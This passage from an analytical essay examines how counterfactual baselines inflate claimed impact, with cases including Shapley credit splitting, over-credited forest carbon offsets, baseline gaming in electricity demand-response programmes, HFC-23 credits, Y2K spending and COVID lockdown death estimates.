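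The method also requires an estimate of the result for every smaller group. Eleven participants can form 2,048 groups, counting the empty one, and only the full group's result is observable. Counterfactual impact requires only one unobservable result per participant.

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, consider Shapley values correct in principle but think this rules them out for most aid work. They object to predicting what the next donation will achieve from what earlier ones did. They describe a farmer who cannot move a lump of rock alone but can with her wife's help. If she judged workers by what the first one achieved, she would conclude that labour is useless and never hire anybody. Campaigns against harmful customs can work the same way. Foot-binding lasted a thousand years in China and ended within a generation once enough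 families had given it up, so an early campaign might have shown almost no results just before the custom collapsed. Côté and Steuwer conclude that donors should accept less precise rankings of charities.

Dividing credit also requires deciding who counts as a participant. In an example from Sempere, an Indian state with 10 million people spends $60 million and vaccinates 30% of them. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, which raises the figure to 35%. The reminders led to 500,000 more vaccinations, at a counterfactual cost of $0.20 each. If the state government is one participant, the charity's share is half of the 500,000, and its cost per vaccination is $0.40. If the government is ten separate bodies, all of which had to do their part, the charity's share falls to one eleventh and its cost rises to $2.20, even though its work is the same. Sempere points out that the charity still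 looks cheaper than the government bodies, which spend about $17 per vaccination. If the costs had been closer, the ranking could easily have changed.

### One partner posing as two

Participants who can influence the list can increase their shares by registering under more than one name. Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, imagine a task worth 1 that requires three skills. One partner has one of the skills and a second partner has the other two. Both are necessary, so each gets 1/2. If the second partner registers under two names, with one skill under each, there appear to be three necessary participants, and each gets 1/3. The second partner then collects 2/3.

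A rule that treats equal participants equally and shares out the whole value must give 1/2 to each of two necessary partners and 1/3 to each of three. One of two partners can therefore raise its total share from 1/2 to 2/3 by posing as two participants. A charity could do this by registering its research team as a separate organisation. So no rule can have both properties and also leave nobody with a reason to use false names.

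Merging can also increase participants' share of the credit. Suppose one skill is essential and either of two others will complete the task. If each skill has a separate owner, the owner of the essential skill gets 2/3 and the other two get 1/6 each. If those two pose as one participant, they become necessary and their combined share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Yokoo and colleagues consider giving shares to skills instead of people, which makes names irrelevant. But then someone who owns both interchangeable skills gets 1/3 by declaring both and 1/2 by hiding one.

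The Shapley value is harder to manipulate when the list of participants is fixed. Basteck and Huettner prove that a group cannot increase its combined share by moving credit among its members, as long as what outsiders add to any group stays the same. In their example, the managers of a company's search and email advertising reassign 12 points of joint success to email alone, and their combined share doesn't change. If they also make display advertising, which another manager runs, look 12 points less useful alongside email, their combined share rises by 2 points, taken from that manager's share.

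*Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) proposed a version of the Shapley value for settings where participants can use false names. By the earlier proof, any rule that removes the incentive to use false names must either treat some equal participants unequally or leave part of the value unshared.

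## How do actors inflate their impact by worsening the alternative?

A partner who registers under two names gets a larger share of the same total impact. An actor can also make the impact itself look larger by lowering the value of the baseline, without improving the outcome.

An actor can inflate its measured impact by making the alternative look worse than it is or by actually making it worse. A forest owner might overstate how much of the forest would otherwise be cleared, which has no effect on the forest itself. A factory that produces extra pollution so that somebody will pay to have it removed does real harm.

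### Credits for trees nobody was going to cut

Much of the evidence on exaggerated baselines comes from REDD+ ("reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation") projects, which protect tropical forests and sell carbon credits. Each credit is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. Verra, a non-profit, runs the standard used to certify the projects discussed here. Under its early rules, a developer chose a "reference area" that supposedly faced the same pressures as the project's forest and measured how fast that area had been losing trees. The developer then used a model to predict how much the project's forest would lose without protection. That prediction was the baseline, and the project earned credits for the difference between it and the loss that satellites later recorded.

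Suppose the model predicts that a forest will lose 100 hectares a year, and satellites record a loss of 20. The project earns credits for 80 hectares. If only 40 hectares would have been lost without the project, it saved 20 and earned four times as many credits as it should have. Raising the prediction to 180 hectares would double its credits without protecting any more forest. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025) write in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* that the more "catastrophic" the baseline, the more credits a project can claim.

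In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) checked the projects' predictions against ex post baselines. They combined six evaluations covering 44 projects, nearly half of those that had produced credits by 2020. Each evaluation compared a project's forest with similar unprotected land, chosen by matching or synthetic control. By these estimates, 36 of the 44 projects reduced deforestation, although the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. Together, the 44 projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5).

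For the typical project, the ratio of hectares claimed to hectares saved was 4.1, with an interval from 2.7 to 7.0. This is an average of the projects' separate ratios, whereas the 10.7 is total hectares claimed divided by total hectares saved, so the largest projects dominate it. Without the nine biggest issuers, the 10.7 falls to about 4.0. The 4.1 somewhat understates the group's overclaiming because it leaves out the eight projects that lost more forest than their comparison areas, for which the ratio would be negative and meaningless. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, had saved more forest than they claimed.

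Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, used synthetic controls to evaluate 52 projects in 12 countries. They estimated that real reductions backed 13.2% of tradable credits, an over-crediting factor of about 7.6. Theirs is one of the six evaluations that Swinfield and colleagues combined, so the two results are not independent. iDiv, a German research centre where one of the team works, reports that 18 of the 52 projects had baselines far higher than the data supported. In Colombia, most projects claimed a deforestation risk more than ten times the team's estimate. But Tang and colleagues also found larger climate benefits than earlier studies had. The science magazine Eos reports that deforestation fell by as much as 99% at one site in the Brazilian Amazon.

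### Where the excess came from

Swinfield and colleagues had enough data on 17 projects to investigate why the claims were so high. The median claim was that protection saved 0.95% of the forest each year, while the median independent estimate was 0.18%. To explain the gap, they started from the independent estimate and replaced its components one at a time with the ones the projects had used.

| Ingredient replaced | Deforestation avoided after the change, % a year | Share of the excess |
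|---|---|---|
| None (independent estimate) | 0.18 | – |
| Loss inside the project, as the project measured it | 0.20 | 2% |
| The project's reference area in place of matched land | 0.64 | 57% |
| The project's forest maps, applied to the reference area | 0.35 | −37% |
| The project's advance model | 0.95 | 78% |

The reference areas were easier to reach than the forests they were meant to represent, and people had already cleared more of them. One project in Peru used land just outside its boundary. That land was on average 13.8 hours' travel from the nearest town with health care, compared with 25.5 hours for the project's own forest. Trees covered 78% of the reference land and 95% of the project's land. Across the 17 projects, reference areas lost a median of 0.69% of their forest a year, compared with 0.41% for independently matched land, though with so few projects that difference could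 be due to chance.

The negative share comes from the developers' own maps, which showed only 0.58 times as much deforestation inside the project areas as the public maps that Swinfield and colleagues used. If the developers' maps also missed deforestation in the reference areas, they would have lowered the baselines, and the advance models must have raised them by even more to reach the figures that the projects claimed. The project documents don't report deforestation in the reference areas, so this step is an inference, and leaving it out cuts the models' share from 78% to about 40%. The shares also depend on the order of the steps, because multiplying by 0.58 takes more off a high rate than off a low one. Most of the separate effects were not statistically significant. The split between reference areas and models is therefore very rough, but it is much clearer that the two together explain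 nearly all of the excess, and the developers had choices to make in both.

Verra had approved several methods for making these predictions. Swinfield and colleagues found that most projects could have reached a more credible figure by using another approved method, or the same one with different settings. Developers and the certification bodies that approve credits both earn more when more credits are sold. The models also didn't have to predict well. West and colleagues describe a test of nine projects' models against past deforestation. On a scale from 0% to 100%, the best scored 11.7% and three scored below 1%. They found one exception, a project on Suruí land that later failed because of illegal mining and cattle ranching. The Suruí helped build its model, and its baseline was the only one of 12 in the Brazilian Amazon whose trend agreed with synthetic controls.

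Over-crediting can also happen through adverse selection, even when the developer doesn't exaggerate. Suppose three owners have forests of equal size that would lose 20, 100 and 180 hectares a year without protection, and a rule gives each of them a baseline of 100, which is correct on average. The owner of the safest forest can join, do nothing, and collect credits for 80 hectares a year. The owner of the most threatened forest would have to prevent 80 hectares of clearing a year before earning any credits, and will probably stay out. Conservation projects tend to be in places where the risk is low, so a high ratio alone doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive.

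### The industry's objections

*Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed case against the critics. It rebuts a study that Thales West and others had published in *Science* that year. Several of the rebuttal's authors work for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one belonged to a Verra advisory group. The other side has a stake too, since Swinfield's co-authors include West and others whose evaluations are in dispute.

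Mitchard and colleagues argue first that West's team used satellite data that hide much of what projects achieve. Let A be the area of a forest and D the part that people really clear. If the satellite detects a share R<sub>d</sub> of the cleared land and wrongly reports a share R<sub>f</sub> of the standing forest as cleared, then

measured loss = R<sub>d</sub>D + R<sub>f</sub>(A − D)

For a project and a comparison area of the same size, subtracting one measured loss from the other gives

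measured saving = (R<sub>d</sub> − R<sub>f</sub>) × true saving

One field study in the drier parts of Africa put R<sub>d</sub> at 0.19 and R<sub>f</sub> at 0.08, so a project that saved 100 hectares there would appear to have saved 11. In wet tropical forest, the figures are 0.83 and 0.002, and the same project would appear to have saved 83. If the African error rates applied everywhere, Swinfield and colleagues' ratio of 10.7 would fall to about 1.2, and there would be almost no scandal. With the wet-forest rates, it would still be about 8.9.

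Swinfield and colleagues tested this objection by comparing public maps with the projects' own. In 36 project areas, a European Union map of tropical moist forest showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, while the projects had reported 0.17%. When they counted degraded land as forest and only lasting clearance as loss, the two sources no longer differed significantly. Either way, the public map was not missing deforestation that the developers had seen. However, Mitchard and colleagues criticized a different dataset, Global Forest Change, which Tang and colleagues also used, so the test doesn't show that dataset to be reliable. It does support the three of the six evaluations that relied on the European map, and the 17-project analysis, which also used that map and still found claims about five times too high.

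Mitchard and colleagues are more persuasive about poor matches. West's team had compared a rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with four areas, three of them mostly savanna. The project lay entirely inside a logging concession and was meant to stop logging from starting there, but none of the four areas had a concession. The results were also unstable. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one filter from the procedure, seven projects switched between success and failure, including one in Colombia that went from 7,000 hectares saved to 2,500 hectares lost. These problems are good reasons to distrust the study's results for any particular project, but weaker reasons to doubt that over-crediting was common, because later evaluations that matched small patches of land, as Mitchard and colleagues recommended, also found over-crediting.

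They also found two calculation errors. West's team had compared the savings with the 89 million credits that projects expected to issue, rather than the 65 million actually issued, and had used the wrong years to convert hectares into carbon. Correcting both errors raises the share of credits backed by real savings from 6.1% to 9.8%.

Verra also objects that the evaluations contradict one another, according to the climate consultancy ClimatePartner. One team found that 33% of 12 Brazilian projects reduced deforestation, while another found that 92% of the same projects did. This is a serious disagreement about whether projects work, but it matters less for over-crediting, because a project can reduce deforestation and still claim credit for four times the reduction it achieved.

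Certifiers have also argued that outsiders overlook local threats. If developers chose forests that were in unusual danger for reasons no public map shows, the matched land would be too safe a comparison and the independent baseline would be too low. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and others, examines how strong such a hidden threat would have to be to justify the credits. The team used accessibility, one of the best-known drivers of deforestation, as a benchmark. According to the University of Oxford's *Unobserved confounders cannot explain the discrepancy between claimed and actual carbon offsets*, the hidden threat would have to be implausibly strong for many of the projects. This doesn't rule out a hidden threat at a particular site. The team also found that some projects deserved more credit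 than they had received.

Verra's last defence is that nobody can predict deforestation. It said critics of its newer rules "assume perfect foresight is possible". Responding to newspaper reports about the older projects, it said nobody could have foreseen, when the baselines were set, that deforestation in Brazil would rise under President Jair Bolsonaro. But an unforeseen rise makes a baseline too low and leaves a project with too few credits. Honest errors should make some baselines too high and others too low, unless something slowed deforestation across the whole tropics, yet only three of the 44 projects had claimed too little.

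### Remembering temptations that never arose

People also exaggerate the alternative when they have no money to gain. The coach who chokes a man and says he would have done worse is defending his character. Psychologists have found that ordinary people do the same in milder form.

Effron, Miller and Monin (2012), in *Inventing racist roads not taken*, ran six experiments on how people use the misdeeds they could have committed but did not. In one, participants had to pick a criminal from a line-up, and the evidence clearly pointed to a white suspect. Some could also have accused a black suspect who was plainly innocent. None did, but they were later more comfortable than the other participants expressing views that might seem racially insensitive. They seem to have taken not making the accusation as evidence of their virtue, although hardly anyone would have made it.

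A later experiment in the series resembles the case of the forest developers more closely. Every participant passed up five chances to accuse an innocent black suspect. The researchers then made some of them worry about seeming prejudiced, and these participants remembered passing up nine on average, according to Medical Xpress' *Rewriting personal history by inventing racist roads not taken* (2012). They were now comparing the same conduct with a remembered past that offered nearly twice as many chances to behave badly.

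The same team found something similar with food in *The unhealthy road not taken* (Effron, Monin and Miller, 2013). In one experiment, weight-conscious people had declined some snacks. Those who then expected to eat cookies rated the declined snacks as unhealthier than those who had only seen the cookies did. The people expecting to eat cookies also gave their diet more of the credit for declining the snacks.

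*Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency* (Effron, Epstude and Roese, 2024) suggests why people find imagined alternatives so useful. People can invent an alternative without the work of collecting facts, and nobody can rerun history to prove it wrong. Since events happened in only one way but could have happened in countless others, people can nearly always find an alternative that supports the conclusion they want. In one study the paper describes, Americans felt less outraged by US soldiers' abuse of Iraqi prisoners after researchers had prompted them to consider whether Saddam Hussein would have done worse.

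These experiments were meant to show that people under moral pressure exaggerate what they could have done, and that pointing to past virtue frees people to behave worse afterwards, which psychologists call moral licensing. The evidence for these two claims is uneven. Many recent attempts to replicate moral licensing have failed. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated one of the founding studies online with 932 Americans. Participants who were first given the chance to choose an outstanding black job candidate were scarcely more likely than others to favour white applicants later. In the version about women, the effect was reversed.

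Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*. They pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The moral licensing effect was about half a standard deviation when other people were watching, and there was no effect when nobody was. The estimate for observed behaviour is fragile because it comes from 11 results and 546 participants, and its range extends down to zero. If it is right, the effect should be stronger in public, where charities and companies make claims about their impact.

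However, Rotella and colleagues left out studies of dieting, and they tested whether good deeds license bad ones, not whether people exaggerate the misdeeds they avoided. The evidence for that exaggeration still comes from three experiments from 2012 and one from 2013, all by the same team, so the habit is plausible but not firmly established.

### Wasting electricity to be paid for saving it

On days when power is scarce, many electricity companies pay customers to use less. The company measures the reduction against a baseline, usually estimated from the customer's own recent consumption, which the customer controls. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (2020) warns that under such a rule customers may use extra power to raise their baselines and earn larger rebates later.

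The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose the baseline is average use over n earlier days, the company pays p for each unit below it, and it calls k such events before the baseline changes. One wasted unit on one of the earlier days raises the average by 1/n. It therefore earns an extra p/n at each event, and pk/n in all. If a unit of electricity costs r, wasting it pays whenever

pk/n > r

With p = $0.50, n = 10 and k = 3, a wasted unit earns $0.50 × 3/10 = $0.15. At r = $0.10, the customer makes a profit of $0.05 on each wasted unit. The customer would break even with two events and lose money with one. A customer who doesn't know how many events are coming can use the expected number for k.

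Suppose a shop normally uses 100 units of electricity a day. For ten days it leaves extra equipment running and uses 120, which raises its baseline to 120 and wastes 200 units at a cost of $20. At each of the three events it goes back to 100, its true no-action baseline, and the company pays it $10 for "saving" 20 units. The shop ends up $10 better off, and the company has paid $30 for no real reduction.

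The formula can also penalise customers for saving power on ordinary days, even though the programme is meant to reduce consumption. Someone who turns off an unneeded light on one of the ten days saves $0.10 on the bill but loses $0.15 in future rebates.

Some customers have acted on these incentives. Camden Yards, the baseball stadium in Baltimore, was enrolled in a programme that paid it for being able to cut its electricity demand. Its staff switched on unneeded stadium lights so that they could switch them off and show a reduction. In 2013 Enerwise, the company that had enrolled the stadium, agreed to pay a $780,000 civil penalty to settle the case with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees US wholesale power markets.

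Two paper mills in Maine did it on a larger scale. Both normally generated much of their own electricity. According to FERC, while the grid operator was measuring their use to set their baselines, the mills generated less and bought more from the grid. Afterwards they went back to generating as usual, and the drop in their purchases looked like a response to the programme. The rules made this more profitable because the baseline average excluded any day on which a mill's offer to cut its use had been accepted. By making an offer every day, a mill could keep its inflated baseline for months. In the formula, k became very large while the cost of the waste stayed the same.

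Rumford Paper settled in 2013 for a $10 million penalty and returned about $2.8 million. FERC ordered the other mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, to pay $5 million and return about $379,000, which Lincoln contested. Both penalties were several times the sums at stake, and merely having to return the money would not deter a firm that expects to be caught only some of the time.

Cases that reach a regulator are weak evidence of how common the practice is. The economists Xu Chen and Andrew Kleit looked for it across a whole wholesale market in *Money for Nothing?* (2016) and found signs that participants were inflating their baselines. This evidence is broader than a handful of prosecutions but less conclusive about motive. A factory that knows it will close for maintenance next week has good reason to sign up now, and its records will show high use followed by a sharp drop, just as if it had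 wasted power on purpose. That would be adverse selection, and the company would again be paying for a reduction that would have happened anyway.

Forest owners can face the same temptation when past clearing sets the baseline. Swinfield and colleagues warn that if people expect a region to join a crediting scheme, they may clear more forest beforehand. The baseline would then be exaggerated even though it accurately recorded how much forest was cleared.

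### A gas worth more as waste

Making the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produces an unwanted gas, HFC-23. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories in developing countries could sell 11,700 credits for each tonne they burned instead of venting, and burning it was cheap. The by-product could therefore bring in more money than the refrigerant.

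A factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year might also produce 200 tonnes of HFC-23 if it runs its process carefully and 300 tonnes if it runs it less carefully. The extra 100 tonnes are worth 1.17 million credits, or $11.7 million at an assumed price of $10 per credit.

| | HFC-23 produced, in tonnes | HFC-23 released, in tonnes | Credits sold, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 200 | 200 | 0 |
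| Payments, process unchanged | 200 | 0 | 2.34 |
| Payments, process run for waste | 300 | 0 | 3.51 |

If the factory makes 300 tonnes of the waste gas instead of 200, it earns another 1.17 million credits, and whoever buys them can emit another 1.17 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. No reduction anywhere offsets those emissions, because with payments the factory releases none of the gas in either case.

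The treaty's officials foresaw the problem, so they limited credits to factories that already existed and capped both the amount of refrigerant and the rate of waste that could earn them. In *Perverse incentives under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM)* (2011), Lambert Schneider examined the factories' monitoring data and found that some plants had produced less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for destroying it. That is hard to explain if the waste was unavoidable. The caps limited how much a factory could gain by producing extra waste, but a factory below them still had a reason to produce more HFC-23 and earn credits for destroying it.

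Unlike with the forest credits, an inspection would support the factory's claim. The inspector would find 300 tonnes of real gas that the factory would have released if it had not burned it. All 300 tonnes are additional if the action begins at the furnace, but only 200 are if it begins when the factory joins the scheme, because the other 100 would never have existed otherwise. A poisoner who knocks the glass from his victim's hand likewise saves a life only if we start counting after he adds the poison. Better measurement of the gas would not expose the factory, so an inspector would have to ask how much it would have produced if nobody had offered to pay.

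### Being paid not to do harm

A payment for not doing harm is worth making only if the harm would otherwise have happened. Someone who would never have cut down a forest might still be paid to leave it standing if they get a logging permit, hire a crew and announce a date. If the payment comes, they never have to carry out the plan, and nobody can check whether they would have. The project in the Congo that kept a logging concession from becoming active may well have prevented real logging, but a market that pays for unused concessions also gives people a reason to obtain ones they would never have used.

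Worsening the alternative becomes extortion when taken far enough, and only the baseline separates the two. Suppose a landowner tells a neighbour, "Pay me $1,000 and I'll leave the forest standing. Otherwise I'll clear it." The neighbour values the view of the forest at $3,000. The table shows how much better or worse off the neighbour is than if the landowner had never made the proposal.

| What the landowner would have done without the proposal | Neighbour pays | Neighbour refuses |
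|---|---|---|
| Cleared the forest for farmland | +$2,000 | $0 |
| Left the forest alone | −$1,000 | −$3,000 |

If the landowner was going to farm the land, the proposal is an offer, because the neighbour can gain from it and loses nothing by refusing. If the landowner would have left the forest alone, it is a threat, and the neighbour loses whether they pay or refuse. The wording and the two outcomes the neighbour must choose between are the same in both cases. Paying is better than refusing by $2,000 in both rows, because the baseline cancels when the neighbour compares the options. Extortion therefore works because a neighbour who thinks only about the next move will pay in either case.

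In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick classifies a proposal as a threat if its consequences make things worse than they would have been in the "normal or expected" course of events, and as an offer if they make things better. He notes that "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what morality requires. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating at all. When the two differ, Nozick uses the one that the person receiving the proposal would prefer, so he counts the slave owner's proposal as a threat.

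A moral baseline stops people from turning threats into offers by doing harm so regularly that everyone comes to expect it. But it requires agreement on what morality demands, which is often what the parties dispute. A factory that had always legally vented its HFC-23 could say it was offering to stop, while its critics could answer that nobody should need paying to stop polluting. The case is easier for extra gas that a factory makes because of the payments. Releasing that gas was neither usual nor morally required, so "pay us or we'll release it" is a threat by either standard.

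## What is a claim to have prevented a catastrophe worth?

A neighbour who pays a landowner to leave a forest standing can at least see the forest afterwards. Someone who pays to prevent a catastrophe sees nothing happen if the work succeeds, and would also see nothing happen if there had never been any danger. A claim of this kind is about a change in risk:

impact = (p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) × L

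Here p<sub>0</sub> is the probability of the catastrophe without the action, p<sub>1</sub> is the probability with it, and L is the loss the catastrophe would cause. Suppose a dam above the hypothetical town has a 1% chance of failing this year and killing 2,000 people, and an engineer's repairs halve that chance. The repairs save 0.005 × 2,000 = 10 lives on average, as many as the clinic saved against the no-action baseline.

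The clinic's effect is hard to measure, and the dam's is much harder, because the dam would almost certainly have held this year without the repair. A researcher would have to watch about 4,700 repaired dams and 4,700 unrepaired ones for a year to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

The difficulty grows with the size of the loss. With 8 billion lives at stake, cutting the risk of human extinction by one in 800 million also saves 10 lives on average, and cutting it by one in a million saves 8,000. Nobody could tell those two cuts apart by observing the actual world, yet the second is worth 800 times as much. Since the size of the population is known, the answer depends on a guess about how much the risk changed.

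### What a quiet outcome shows

Suppose a country spends heavily to prevent a disaster and no disaster comes. One observer says that any country that did nothing had a 90% chance of disaster, and any that prepared had a 1% chance. A sceptic says there was never any danger.

| What happens | Chance of this if the danger was real | Chance of this if there was no danger |
|---|---|---|
| A country that prepared has no disaster | 99% | 100% |
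| A country that did nothing has no disaster | 10% | 100% |

Someone who began by giving each view a 50% chance should still give the first 49.7% after seeing the prepared country escape. The quiet outcome shows that the preparations did not fail, but it hardly bears on whether anyone needed them. During the COVID-19 pandemic many people called this the *prevention paradox*: the better the prevention works, the more it looks like a waste. (Epidemiologists also use the term for something else, a measure that helps a population a great deal while doing little for each person in it.)

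The second row is much more informative. If an unprepared country also escapes, the probability that the danger was real falls to about 9%. It falls this far only because the first observer predicted near-certain disaster for unprepared countries. If the observer had predicted a 1% chance of disaster, one such country escaping would have barely changed the probability.

### The year-2000 bug

Early programmers often saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems could read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s governments and companies found and repaired affected code, at a cost some estimates put as high as $500 billion worldwide. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with the backing of the United Nations and the World Bank, announced that hard work had averted a crisis. It also conceded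 that, because the work had succeeded, the full extent of the threat "will never be known".

Countries that did little to prepare for the Y2K bug provide at least partial evidence of what would have happened without repairs. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) points out that Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999 and that Eastern Europe ignored the bug almost entirely. A British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to stay out of Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Nothing serious happened in any of these countries, or in the many small firms and schools elsewhere that had done no repairs. The Cooperation Center's index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Center found no significant differences in outcomes between countries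 that started early and late starters.

Defenders of the spending answer that poorer countries depended less on computers. That can't fully explain the index, which already adjusts for the number of systems, though each system may have mattered more in Sweden. Quiggin finds the argument absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that by the standard account of the bug, the worst trouble should have come in places still running old mainframes and 1970s code.

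A better answer is that the late starters benefited from the early starters' work, so they weren't an untreated group. According to the Cooperation Center, repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 but only a few cents once programmers had built good automatic tools. A fall that steep could account for much of the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. Early testers had also found that serious faults occurred in only a few situations, so nobody else had to search every lift and power station. The treatment had reached the comparison group, as it does when patients from the control towns take the bus to a clinic. Quiggin replies that if waiting and borrowing worked so well for Italy, Australia should have tried it instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. That is a good argument about Australia, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to build the tools.

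The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the $100 billion spent in the United States was necessary. It was somewhat surprised by how well other countries had done, and suggested that they had done more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders knew, that multinational companies had helped, and that some operators had switched to manual control or set their clocks back. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, also said that people abroad had hidden their problems out of embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. That could explain a low count of glitches, but not the absence of failures too large to hide, such as the collapse of a country's electricity supply.

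The comparison is therefore strong evidence against the predictions of general breakdown, but much weaker evidence about whether banks and payroll offices needed to repair their software. For most other systems, Quiggin thinks the right alternative was "fix on failure", which means waiting for something to break and then mending it. He argues that most small businesses did this without much trouble. With that baseline, the spending has to be weighed against the cost of a few days' disruption instead of the cost of a collapse.

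Some of the money also paid for information about p<sub>0</sub> itself. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips embedded in machinery to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had cut the prediction to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Anyone who used the older figure in January 2000 to estimate what the repairs had prevented was using a baseline that the repairers' own tests had refuted.

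Quiggin attributes the overspending to officials' lopsided incentives. A manager who recommended fixing systems only when they failed would take the blame for any breakdown and get little thanks for the savings. Recommending that everything be repaired carried almost no risk, because if nothing broke, people could credit the repairs.

### 3.1 million deaths averted

The bug's defenders never quantified the disaster they had prevented, but epidemiologists did so for the first wave of COVID-19. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) estimated that measures such as school closures and lockdowns had averted 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million) in 11 countries by 4 May 2020.

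*Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (NIHR Imperial BRC, 2020) used recorded deaths to estimate R, the average number of people each infected person infects. R was about 3.8 before governments acted and 0.66 by early May. To model a world without interventions, the paper kept R at its starting level, which led to about 3.2 million deaths. That is 0.85% of the roughly 375 million people in the 11 countries studied. If the virus killed 1% of the people it infected, about 85% of the population would have had to catch it within a few months to produce that many deaths. The paper estimated that 3.2% to 4.0% actually caught it.

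Like the simulated world without vaccines, this baseline assumes that people don't respond to the danger. They keep meeting, commuting and shopping while hundreds of thousands die. A change in behaviour would matter because infections compound. With R at 3.8, one case leads to about 790 new cases in the fifth round of transmission. If frightened people had cut R to 2 on their own, that number would have been 32.

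Flaxman and his co-authors called the world without interventions "illustrative only" and wrote that R would probably have fallen even if governments had done nothing, which makes their estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted too high. They also noted that the estimate left out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused, which makes it too low. They thought the figure plausible because it changed little when they varied the time between infections and the time from symptoms to death, but all those tests assumed that people would not have changed their behaviour without interventions.

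The number was repeated without its caveat. In Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, Flaxman says that the measures "have saved about 3.1 million lives". *The coronavirus response* reports that the Belgian state then cited the research in court to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 people.

In a commentary on Flaxman's paper, Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) objected that R falls without any government action, both because the virus runs out of people to infect and because people become careful. Some 96% of the population had yet to catch the virus by May, so the first reason can explain little of the fall unless the people most likely to spread it had caught it early. The second is the stronger objection. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* explains that in Flaxman's model R can change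 only on the day a government introduces a measure. If people had started staying at home a week before a lockdown, the model would have had to attribute the effect to some official measure.

The estimate of lives saved also depends on assumptions about who spreads the virus. *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, an article that opposes lockdowns, cites a model by Colombo and others in which some people are more susceptible or have more contacts than others. The virus reaches those people first and then spreads more slowly, so the model predicts fewer deaths without interventions. It put the lives saved at 132,400, less than a twentieth of the 3.1 million estimate. It also predicted deaths two weeks ahead more accurately than the model behind that estimate, which counts in its favour, but those forecasts tested how well it described the actual epidemic, not how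 well it estimated deaths without interventions.

Flaxman and colleagues replied to one group of critics in *Nature* later in 2020, and the following year much of the same team used a different baseline. In *Comparing the responses of the UK, Sweden and Denmark to COVID-19*, Mishra, Scott and colleagues (2021) asked what would have happened if each country had adopted another's policies. Sweden had relied mostly on voluntary measures, so this baseline allows for people changing their behaviour without a lockdown. With Swedish policies, about 25,000 more people would have died in Britain, according to the trade publication Just Auto. The 2020 model had estimated that interventions in Britain saved 470,000 lives.

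The two British figures don't contradict each other, because one compares what happened to a world with no measures and no caution, and the other to a milder policy that some government actually chose. The second comparison is much closer to the real choice facing a minister deciding whether to order a lockdown, but it is still uncertain. The team calculated that a British-style lockdown would have cut Swedish deaths in the first wave by about three-quarters, whereas Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021), in *The lockdown effect*, used a synthetic control and estimated that a nine-week lockdown would have cut them by 38%. They also found from data on people's movements that Swedes had restrained themselves substantially, though less than they would have under a lockdown. All these estimates imply that the measures saved lives, but the 3.1 million figure is so large mostly because its baseline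 is an implausible world in which people took no precautions.

### When the loss is the whole future

Sweden gave epidemiologists something to compare with, but claims about preventing extinction have no comparison population. They also count everyone who might otherwise have lived later as part of the loss. *Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”* mentions an estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> future people. If that were right, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> would save a trillion lives on average, more than any clinic, vaccine or dam could.

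The philosopher David Thorstad has shown how much such figures depend on the centuries after this one. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) extended a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and he published the argument as *High risk, low reward* (2023). Suppose every century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future, including this century, is

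v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 0.2, roughly the risk that many people who worry about extinction give for this century, the future is worth only 4v, because humanity would probably not last long enough for it to be worth more.

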